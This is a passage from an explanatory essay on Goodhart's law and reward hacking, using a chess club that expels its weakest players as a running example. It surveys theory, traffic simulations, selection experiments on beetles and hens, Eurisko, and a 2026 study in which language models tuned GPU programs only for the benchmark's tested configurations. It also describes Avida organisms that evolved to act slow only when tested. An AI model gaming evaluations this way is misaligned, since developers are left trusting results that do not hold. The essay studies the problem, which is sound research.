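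*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a regularity can fail, all of which can happen to player ratings.

The regressional variant comes from noise. A rating reflects skill plus some luck, so choosing players with high ratings also means choosing lucky ones. If the standard deviation is 200 points for skill and 100 for luck, skill accounts for 80% of the variance in ratings. A player rated 300 points above average then has an expected skill only 240 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. But it describes this variant as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust for the noise.

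In the extremal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal in the ordinary range but not outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for, so the highest readings no longer predict damage in the usual way. Among clubs with a stable membership, a higher average probably goes with better play and livelier competition. A club that averages 1900 because it has one member is outside that range. *Embedded Agency* says this variant is harder to anticipate than noise, because the optimiser's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

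The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure by some means other than advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can change pupils' grades to higher ones without teaching them anything. In the club, someone could edit the rating list. A coach could also train members to exploit the habits of the outside opponents who determine their ratings, which would raise the ratings but help little against anyone else.

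The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Club members who know they will be expelled for a low rating might likewise protect their ratings by not playing again after a lucky run.

Removing weak players fits the causal variant best. The average used to rise because players learned, and the optimiser now raises it without any learning. The ratings are accurate, luck plays no part and no member is scheming, but if the optimiser keeps removing players until one is left, the case is also extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

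The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is partly right for ratings. If luck follows a bell curve, the players with the highest ratings are still the best choice, even though they are weaker than they look, so someone who relies on the ratings will be disappointed but won't do harm.

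That depends on how large the errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome turns on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case and allow the gap to depend on the goal. When skill and luck both follow bell curves and skill varies more, they find that the expected skill of players rated more than m points above average approaches

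m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for large m. Here a is the variance of skill, b is the variance of luck, and c is their covariance. With the figures above and no covariance, this is 0.8m, so a stricter threshold always selects stronger players. The correlation between rating and skill among those selected still falls towards zero, which means that the ratings say less and less about who is best within the group.

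In another of their examples, the measure's largest errors are enormous and occur when the goal is low. Pushing the measure upwards then drives the goal to its minimum. For example, if the clerk who keeps the rating list sometimes typed an extra digit, but only for beginners, anyone who picked the top-rated player would get a beginner.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope for an objective that is incomplete but safe, so that raising it never lowers the intended goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. They compare policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. If J₁(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) is its total under another, the pair of reward functions is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ such that

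J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the club, coaching and expulsion are such a pair. Coaching that adds 40 points to every rating gives an average of 1490 and keeps all ten players, while expelling the weakest gives an average of 1500. The objective therefore ranks expulsion higher, although the designer prefers coaching.

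An objective that leaves something out doesn't always conflict with what its designer wants. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the objective rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a plan that scores higher never leaves fewer rooms clean than one that scores lower. If it rewards only the attic, the objective is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though it leaves fewer rooms clean.

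The two-room objective stops being safe once the robot can act at random. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, so its expected score and expected number of clean rooms are both 0.6. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so its expected score is only 0.5, but it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. The first policy scores higher, even though the owner prefers the second.

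Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every policy is available, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. So a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the intended goal does. Limiting the comparison to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't help.

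The proof is simplest for policies that can remember the past. Take a policy that is best under both functions and another that is worst under both, and choose between them with a weighted coin. Under each function, any other policy is as good as the coin at some weighting. Suppose a policy matches a 60% chance of the best policy under the first function and a 40% chance under the second. A fair coin is then worse than this policy under the first function and better under the second, so the two functions rank them in opposite orders. This can be ruled out only if every policy matches the same weighting under both functions, in which case both rank all policies the same way.

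For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the intended goal without being constant. It can treat two policies as tied when the goal prefers one of them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a policy that scores badly on the proxy but does great good counts as a conflict, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find such a policy. For example, a robot won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

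*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects the unhackability standard as too restrictive and starts from how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the "base policy", and picks a quantity that tracks the goal under it. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a quantity that correlates with the intended goal under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy serves the intended goal less well than the base policy did. In the club, the base policy could be ordinary coaching with a stable membership, where the average does track learning. Removing members would count as hacking if the designer would rather have kept the ordinary club.

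### Cars that never merge

These theorems show that conflicts exist, but not how often trained systems run into them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed objectives, trained agents on them and measured how well the agents did on the intended goal. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging the neural networks 100- to 10,000-fold, depending on the simulation.

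| Simulation | Flaw in the objective | Intended goal got worse | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
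| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, the intended goal got worse, and in four of those five the change was abrupt.

In the clearest case, average speed stands in for commute time. Cars from a ramp try to join a busy highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving ones. It can observe only its own cars and those immediately in front of and behind them. The designers want short commutes, and rewarding a high average speed seems to serve the same goal.

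Smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger networks kept the self-driving cars stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer, since the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

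Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 22 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the average speed is 20 × 25 divided by 21, or about 23.8 metres per second, counting the waiting car's speed as zero. The average is therefore higher when the car doesn't merge.

Unlike an expelled player, who no longer counts towards the average, the stopped car still counts, at the lowest possible speed. The agent gains because that car would slow down the others if it moved. A chess club could do something similar by keeping a beginner on its membership list but banning them from practice, so that stronger players don't lose time to easy games. So counting every member would not protect someone whose participation lowers other people's scores.

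The objective that measured speed only near the merge is closer to the example of removing weak opponents, because it ignores cars elsewhere entirely. Pan and colleagues compare it to a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

Two of the five failures are more debatable. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible infections could be politically damaging. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This is worse only for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, given prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Many people would prefer what the larger networks did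 in both cases, whereas almost no one would want cars to stay on the ramp, as they did in the traffic simulation.

Some flawed objectives worked well. One in Riverraid rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the intended goal was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still while the game ran on. With another Riverraid objective, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks didn't lower performance on the intended goal, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

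A designer might try to catch these problems by checking whether the objective and the intended goal rise together. Pan and colleagues found that they usually did, even where reward hacking occurred. The exception was a traffic simulation in which higher average speed went with longer commutes. But in a similar simulation where the self-driving cars imitated human drivers, Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed clearly went with shorter commutes. Someone who watched ordinary traffic would therefore have had good reason to choose average speed as the objective.

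### How much optimisation it takes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about the eventual outcome, and the early gains can be real. They also prove that small increases in the objective make people better off if it covers the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity and the optimiser wastes no resources. This is why the total in the recommender example rose at first. Revenue and engagement were scarce, so improving them added more to the total than the loss of diversity and well-being took away, until all four were equal.

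Failures in today's AI systems also tend to be less dramatic than the theorem allows. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that large models rarely fail a task completely and more often learn to look good under evaluation without doing what the developers wanted.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known cases are benign, but argue that extreme capability would change this. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random does little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

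They prove that to keep such an agent above the threshold, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the intended goal. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, the threshold and a number slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the other number is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 billion bits.

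That is less than 300 megabytes, which is small for a modern training set. Marklund and colleagues get impossible amounts by supposing that a single safe outcome could take terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes as alternatives. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which is an assumption of the theorem. Its basic version also assumes that nothing can be learned about the value of one outcome from the value of similar ones. A designer who objects to expelling the weakest player would presumably object to expelling the second weakest too, and a capable system could infer this. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value and argue that the amount required is still very large, but leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. They also prove that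 a suitably limited optimiser can improve on the starting point.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, focuses instead on where the designer has checked the objective. An error that is small in the tested cases may be much larger for the policies that optimisation finds. If the objective were never wrong by more than some amount ε for any available policy, the policy with the highest score would be at most 2ε worse than the best one. A designer could compare average ratings with actual learning in thirty ordinary clubs and find only a small error. But if none of those clubs expels everyone below average at the end of each round, the comparison sets no limit on the error for a policy that does.

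## Selection experiments on animals and on evolving programs

Biologists and programmers have often run rounds similar to the chess club's. They score a population, discard part of it and let the rest produce the next generation. A beetle or a hen knows nothing about the objective, so if its descendants score well in a way nobody wanted, the cause is the selection procedure and not anyone's bad intentions.

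### Beetles bred for small populations

In *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium castaneum* (1976), the biologist Michael Wade described breeding flour beetles by selecting whole populations instead of individual beetles. Each treatment had 48 populations, each founded by 16 adults. After 37 days, Wade counted the adults. In one treatment, the largest populations supplied the founders for the next round, and in another, the smallest did. In a control treatment, each population founded one successor, so no population could displace another.

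The treatments diverged within three or four rounds. After nine rounds, the line selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and the line selected for small ones averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

The line selected for large populations ended at 178 adults, below the level of more than 200 at which the controls had started. Over the same period, the control populations shrank to about 50, because competition within each population favoured beetles whose behaviour kept numbers down. Selecting the largest populations therefore mostly prevented a decline. Without Wade's controls, the result could have been mistaken for growth.

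The small line resembles the cancer story because its objective was a low count of living things. Beetles could meet it by laying fewer eggs or by eating each other's young. Goldsby and colleagues note that cannibalism rates were higher when the smallest populations supplied the founders than when the largest did. A cannibal has an advantage over the other beetles in its population, but a population of cannibals stays small. Selection for small populations therefore favored what benefited the individual beetle, while selection for large ones worked against it.

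Many readers know the experiment from *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. In the version on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says the adult insects adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than restraining their breeding and living in peace with enough food for all.

The essay is right that cannibalism increased under selection for low numbers, but it doesn't mention that Wade also selected for high numbers and that cannibalism fell in those populations. This is the best evidence that the objective caused the difference. The essay's flat "no" is also too strong. Wade attributed the differences in population size partly to cannibalism and partly to changes in fecundity, development time and body weight, so some of the small populations may have been small because the beetles bred less. Neither Wade's summary of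 the results nor Goldsby and colleagues mention a preference for female larvae.

### Hens that gain by harming their cage-mates

Egg producers often keep several hens in one cage, where they compete for food and space and sometimes peck each other to death. A breeder who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. This can backfire if a hen lays well because she keeps the others away from the food.

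Suppose four peaceful hens share a cage and each lays 200 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 20 more than she otherwise would, but causes each of her cage-mates to lay 40 fewer. These figures are invented.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Eggs from each aggressive hen | Eggs from the whole cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | – | 800 |
| 1 | 160 | 220 | 700 |
| 2 | 120 | 180 | 600 |
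| 3 | 80 | 140 | 500 |
| 4 | – | 100 | 400 |

In every mixed cage, each aggressive hen lays 60 more eggs than each peaceful one, so a breeder who picks the best layer in each cage will pick an aggressive hen whenever there is one. If the chosen hens' daughters inherit their aggression, the flock ends up in the bottom row, where every hen lays half as many eggs as the peaceful hens did. A breeder who compares whole cages will choose the cage in the top row.

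Each hen's record is accurate, as the chess ratings were, but it leaves out her effect on her cage-mates. The hen that laid 220 eggs gained 20 of them by causing her cage-mates to lay 120 fewer. Choosing her makes the selection term of the Price equation positive, but the transmission term is negative and larger in magnitude, because her daughters have to live with hens like themselves.

William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, tested the alternative in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). He put hens with the same father together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a group. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line with one hen per cage.

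Among the selected hens, annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. By the fourth, it was similar to that of the unselected hens, which were caged alone and so safe from attack. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed.

"Per hen housed" means that Muir divided the eggs by the number of hens originally placed in the cages, including those that later died. This is like keeping departed players in a chess club's average. The rate of laying among living hens rose much less, from 0.52 eggs a day to 0.68, while average survival rose from 169 days to 348. The hens laid about 1.3 times as fast and lived about twice as long, which together account for most of the increase. Measuring only the rate among living hens would have missed the larger part of the improvement, and could have made a cage in which most of the hens had died look almost as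 productive as a full one.

Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, an essay series on the history of group selection, says that breeding from the best individual hens lowered egg production, while breeding from the best cages raised it by 160% in six generations. The 160% matches the rise from 91 eggs to 237. But Muir's comparison line in the 1996 paper was unselected, so those figures show how well choosing cages worked and don't measure the effect of choosing individuals. Muir was also surprised by how quickly mortality fell. The drop from 68% to 8.8% in one generation is larger than the breeder's equation would usually predict, and differences between the years may have contributed.

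Selecting groups doesn't always work this well. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (2013) lists the conditions that favour it: groups are small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange members, and no survivor of a failed group breeds in a new one. Many biologists doubt that these conditions often occur in nature. Muir's cages came close to meeting all of them, because a breeder can decide which birds live together.

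Goldsby and colleagues tested one of the conditions on evolving programs. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program could earn extra processing time, which let it copy itself faster, by performing one of five logic tasks. The hardest task earned the most time, so programs did best within their group by specialising in it. But every so often, the system drew five groups at random and replaced another group with a copy of the one whose members performed the largest number of different tasks.

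When programs competed only within their groups, the groups ended up performing an average of 0.8 of the five tasks. When the groups also competed with each other, the average was 4.5. But it fell to 3.0 if 5% of new programs landed in a different group from their parent, and to 2.1 if 20% did. This is probably because highly rewarded specialists spread into groups that had kept a mixture. Similarly, moving hens between cages would let aggressive hens benefit from peaceful ones again.

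### Ships that sank themselves

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, designed the program Eurisko to discover new ideas and new rules of thumb for finding them. In 1981, he used it to enter a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules set out the trade-offs between armour, weapons, speed and cost.

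In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes how the program altered a fleet, simulated a battle against another version and looked for the differences between winner and loser. It turned these into design rules, such as "more armour is better", which it used to limit later changes. Lenat checked the results about every 12 hours, deleting rules that looked wrong and rewarding those he liked. The program ran for about 1300 hours over the project's two years. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, but credited the program with all the innovative designs.

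Most competitors brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships but destroyed the whole enemy fleet. Eurisko won the tournament, and the organisers changed the rules for the following year.

The new rules also had loopholes. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes one that let a damaged ship shoot at itself and sink so that it wouldn't lower the fleet's agility. Eurisko won again in 1982.

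The better-known version of this story comes from Gladwell's *How David Beats Goliath* (2009), a magazine article about underdogs who win by unusual methods. Gladwell writes that the fleet's agility had become one of the criteria of success in battle, and quotes Lenat as saying that a damaged ship would sink itself to raise the fleet's agility again. Lenat had published the main point of the story within about a year of the tournament, so it doesn't rest only on his memory decades later.

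Sinking a damaged ship closely resembles removing weak chess players. A damaged ship is less agile, and the fleet's score improves once that ship no longer counts. In the 1983 passage, Lenat doesn't say whether fleet agility was the minimum across ships or the average, but sinking the ship raises it in either case. Suppose ten ships each have an agility of 6, and damage reduces one of them to 1. The minimum falls to 1 and the average to 5.5, and sinking the damaged ship restores both to 6. If fleet agility were a total, the damage would lower it from 60 to 55, and sinking the ship would lower it further, to 54.

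Commenters in online discussions of Eurisko have objected that the published rules allowed ships to fire only on the enemy. If so, either the tournament used different rules or the story is wrong. It is also unclear how much the trick mattered. In the *EURISKO* paper, Lenat attributes the 1982 victory to a few ships with powerful weapons and almost no defence, which led the last opponent to resign without firing.

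The accounts of the first fleet also conflict. In Gladwell's 2009 article, Lenat recalls an enormous number of small ships with powerful weapons, no defence and no mobility. This matches the 1983 description of the ships' number and speed, but contradicts it on armour and weapons. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives the 1983 version, with 96 ships and heavy armour. Johnson interviewed Lenat and quoted the 1983 paper, so this isn't independent confirmation, but both accounts were written within three years of the tournament. Lenat may have been mixing up the two fleets by 2009, since most of the ships in the 1982 fleet had no armour.

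Lenat's general observation that any finite set of rules is "a very incomplete approximation of reality" holds for both years (quoted in a passage from Gladwell's article that the game designer Raph Koster reprints in *How David Beats Goliath*). Unlike Eurisko, the other players filled the gaps in the rules with their ideas about real navies, which don't sink their own damaged ships to make the fleet look faster.

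Eurisko's rules of thumb also competed with each other. Each idea in the program had a "worth", and each rule gained worth by producing valuable ideas. In one run, Johnson writes, a rule's worth kept rising, as if it had made an important discovery. Lenat found that the rule searched for the most valuable new ideas and entered its own name as their creator.

### A crashed opponent and a failed safeguard

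Two older examples come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection by Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues of stories from researchers who evolve programs. Most of the stories are recollections by the people involved, so they are better evidence that such things happen than of how often they happen.

In 1997, students in a graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe in which a player needs five marks in a row and the board has no edges. One entry was a neural network produced by artificial evolution, and its move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that made such a move at the start. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

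The network improved its record without playing tic-tac-toe any better. In the chess club, a player who wants a higher win rate gains by removing the strongest opponents, but this network did not need to target particular opponents. It could defeat any program that stored the board in the usual way, however well that program played. The distant move earned wins only because the contest counted a crash as a loss, and it would have earned nothing if the organisers had thrown out games that ended in a crash.

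The second case concerns Avida, the system that Goldsby and colleagues later used. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

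Copying speeds levelled off for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the main environment. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. The system measured them as slow and let them through, and they then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

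Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test. Ofria finally stopped copying speeds from increasing by tracking them in the main environment and deleting any organism that became faster than its ancestors.

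The system deleted organisms that were fast when tested, while the ordinary competition for space favoured those that were fast the rest of the time. Under both pressures, an organism did best if it was slow in the test and fast outside it, even though nobody had rewarded organisms for deceiving the test. This case differs slightly from the removal of weak players, because here the designer was deliberately removing part of the population, and the population evolved so that fast organisms escaped removal.

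### Fast programs for the cases that counted

Modern language models can take the place of random mutation. In Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, three of them wrote programs for the graphics chip in an Apple computer: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. There were ten tasks from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each run began with a working but slow program and repeated four steps for 10 to 15 rounds:

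1. The model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed results from the latest attempt.
2. It wrote a new version.
3. The system ran the new version on a few test configurations, such as three different problem sizes, and measured its speed and correctness.
4. The new version replaced the old one only if it had a higher score. Otherwise the system discarded it.

The population was about as small as possible, with one survivor and one challenger. Each program's score was the geometric mean of its speeds across the test configurations, with each speed measured as a fraction of the hardware's maximum. One wrong result reduced the whole score to zero. After the last round, Gallego measured the survivor on one more configuration, which had not been used in the selection. The instructions required programs that worked for any configuration, and nobody asked the models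 to exploit the test.

In 53 of the 65 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the test configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the improvement didn't carry over to the unseen configuration. Gallego examined all 16 and sorted them by cause.

| What happened | Failed wins |
|---|---|
| The program was tuned for the tested configurations and correct but neglected elsewhere | 9 |
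| The program gave wrong results in a part that the tests never ran | 2 |
| The program's method suited the tested data or sizes and little else | 3 |
| The improvement was genuine, but the unseen configuration left no room for it | 2 |

The clearest example of the first kind is a cryptographic task in which every test used polynomials of degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 added a fast route for degree 2, describing it as "the benchmark case", and the program became 8.14 times as fast as the original. On the unseen configuration, which used degree 3, the new program ran at 0.90 times the original speed. On a scientific task, a program by GPT-5.5 ran at 2.95 times the original speed in the tests but 0.23 times on the unseen size.

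A program could favour the tested cases without checking for them. In another task, Opus rewrote a shared routine to run quickly when the program used three copies per thread, as the tests did. The unseen configuration needed fifteen copies, which overloaded the chip's fastest storage and cut the speed to about a third of the original. The code didn't mention the tested configuration, so someone reading it for suspicious conditions would have found none.

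Of the 16 failed wins, the two incorrect programs had shown the largest gains in the tests. Gemini's program ran 36.5 times as fast as the original and Opus's ran 10.6 times as fast, but both failed on the unseen configuration. Gemini's program contained a wrong constant that affected only calculations outside the tests, so the selection loop could not detect the error.

In the three cases where the method was unsuitable, the tested data happened to have a feature that other data lacked. For example, Gemini wrote a program for sorting numbers into groups that gave a 6.87-fold speedup when the numbers were evenly spread, but only a 1.02-fold speedup when most of them fell into a few groups.

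In another of these cases, the average hid a slowdown. A simulation program by Opus scored 1.13 times as high as the original, although it ran at only 0.96 times the original speed on the two larger of three grids. Because the score was a geometric mean, the program must have been about 1.57 times as fast on the smallest grid, and the loop accepted it because of that one gain. On the unseen grid, which was between the tested sizes, it was again slower than the original.

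The two benign failures had nothing to do with the test, so counting them as gaming would exaggerate the problem. In one, both the original and the improved program reached 97% of the hardware's limit on the unseen configuration, which left almost no room for improvement.

The other 37 wins did carry over to the unseen configurations, and many were large. In one cryptographic task, the successful programs ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the original on the unseen configuration, even though it used a different number system. In another, a program by Opus was 17.3 times as fast in the tests and 17.5 times as fast on the unseen configuration. Selection by score therefore produced real improvements more often than not.

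However, four of these 37 successes are doubtful. The descriptions of three tasks had accidentally named the configuration that Gallego was holding back, and some models wrote code specifically for it. For example, one description gave a quantity as "3329 or 8380417", and GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each value. The program passed the final test, but that test could no longer show whether the program would work for a third value.

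Gallego repeated the three tasks with and without the accidental hints. Without the hints, the special routes that depended on them disappeared. In one task, the programs were still more than ten times as fast as the original on the unseen configuration, so the special route had been unnecessary. But GPT-5.5's program for the task with two values fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. Eight of the nine programs written without hints passed, compared with seven of the nine written with them, so the hints had not inflated the overall pass rate.

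Unlike the expelled chess players, the unseen configurations were left out of the score by the designer beforehand rather than removed by the optimiser. The search then improved what the score covered while the rest got worse, as in Wang and Huang's model, where effort shifts towards whatever an evaluation measures.

Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone can produce this behaviour, without any intention to cheat. That is clearly true of beetles, but it is harder to establish for these models. Beetle mutations arise without regard to their effects, whereas the models read the results for each configuration and sometimes mentioned the benchmark in their explanations. The experiment shows that gaming can arise without anyone asking for it, but it doesn't separate the effect of selection from tendencies the models already had. Experiments on agents that tamper with tests address more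 directly whether a model that can tell what its users want will still pursue the score.

The 30% figure is also uncertain. Gallego used one type of chip and ran most combinations of model and task only once. In three repeated runs, one program failed in the same way and to nearly the same degree, but through a different shortcut. Another carried over as well as before, and the third run didn't reproduce the earlier win. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the causes under fixed rules, and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI grader, which couldn't see the first grades, examined 21 programs. It agreed on the cause for 15 of them and on whether the program had gamed the test for 18.

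A mathematical argument in the same paper suggests that the problem doesn't depend on these particular models. Suppose a test contains 48 problems drawn at random from 12 equally common types. By chance, some types will appear more often than others. A searcher can sort the types into six pairs and, for each pair, submit a program that does better on one type and equally worse on the other. If the program scores higher than a neutral one, the type it favors is the more common of the two in the test. After six comparisons, the searcher can build a program that favors the more common type in every pair. This program has a higher measured average than the neutral one, although their true averages are the same.

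If a program can gain or lose 50 points out of 100 on each type, the expected rise is at least 3 points, and it was about 14 in Gallego's simulations. The argument holds even if the searcher never sees the problems and knows only which of two programs scored higher. Any procedure that keeps the better program reveals this.

Gallego also proves a limit on how far this can go. With probability at least 1 − β, no program that the searcher tries has a measured score more than r above its true score, where

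r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

Here B is the range of possible scores, N is the number of randomly drawn test configurations, and k is the number of bits of feedback the searcher receives. The limit rises with more feedback and falls with more configurations. With ten rounds of one-bit feedback, three configurations and β = 0.05, r is 1.33 times the range of scores, so the limit guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would require about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the searcher also sees exact speeds for every configuration, as the models did.

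## Schools, hospitals and recommenders that lose the people who lower their scores

A breeder decides which hens reproduce, and a programmer can delete a weak program. Schools and hospitals have less control over their pupils and patients, but governments often judge them by the average result of those who sit a test or have an operation. If a weak pupil is away on the day of the test, the school's average rises, just as the chess club's average rises when its weakest player leaves. The same can happen to companies that run speech recognisers or news feeds, because users who get poor results may leave, and their results are then no longer counted.

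### Suspensions around test dates

The economist David Figlio looked for this effect in Florida, where the state rewarded schools for their test results. Low-scoring pupils might get longer suspensions simply because they behave worse, so Figlio studied incidents in which a school had suspended two pupils together. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that the study covered 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. In 60% of the incidents, one pupil received a longer suspension than the other.

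Schools suspended lower-achieving pupils for 2.35 days on average and higher-achieving pupils for 1.91. They punished low achievers more harshly throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades with high-stakes tests.

The timing of the suspensions is better evidence of gaming than the average difference in their length, which is less than half a day. One pupil may have deserved the longer suspension, for example by starting the fight. But it is hard to see why weaker pupils would start more of the fights around test dates, and only in the grades whose scores counted.

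### Test exemptions in Texas

Texas schools had a more formal way to leave pupils out in the 1990s. They could exempt some pupils, including those in special education, from a state test. The state gave each school one of four ratings, based on its dropout rate, its attendance rate and the share of pupils who passed the test. A school had to meet every requirement for its pupils as a whole and for each of four subgroups, so a few failures in one small group could lower its rating.

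Suppose 76 of a school's 100 pupils would pass. If the rating it wants requires an 80% pass rate, the school can reach it by exempting five pupils who would fail, because 76 out of 95 is 80%. If the rating requires 90%, the school would have to exempt 16, and exempting only five would gain it nothing. Texas changed the required pass rates from year to year, which changed how much each school could gain from an exemption. In a 2006 study, Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used these changes to test whether schools exempted more pupils when they had more to gain.

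*Included To Be Excluded*, Choi's study of the same Texas system, summarises Cullen and Reback's result as positive but moderate. Schools with more to gain were more likely to increase their exemptions, but Cullen and Reback did not find that the number of pupils exempted also rose with the potential gain. Choi also points out that Cullen and Reback had to infer the pressure on each school from a model of the rating rules, so a mistake in the model would distort their estimate.

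Choi used a change in the rules instead. Before 1999, the scores of special-education pupils did not count towards a school's rating, so a school could protect its rating by placing weak pupils in special education. In 1999, under pressure from disability groups, the state began to count all of these pupils' scores. But the committees of parents and school staff that oversaw each pupil's special education could still grant exemptions.

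The new rule rewarded the school for exempting special-education pupils who would fail. Suppose ten of the school's 100 pupils are in special education and four of those ten would pass. Under the old rule, the school's pass rate was 72 out of 90, or 80%. If all 100 pupils take the test, the rate drops to 76%. If the school exempts the six special-education pupils who would fail, the rate is 76 out of 94, or about 81%, which is higher than before the reform.

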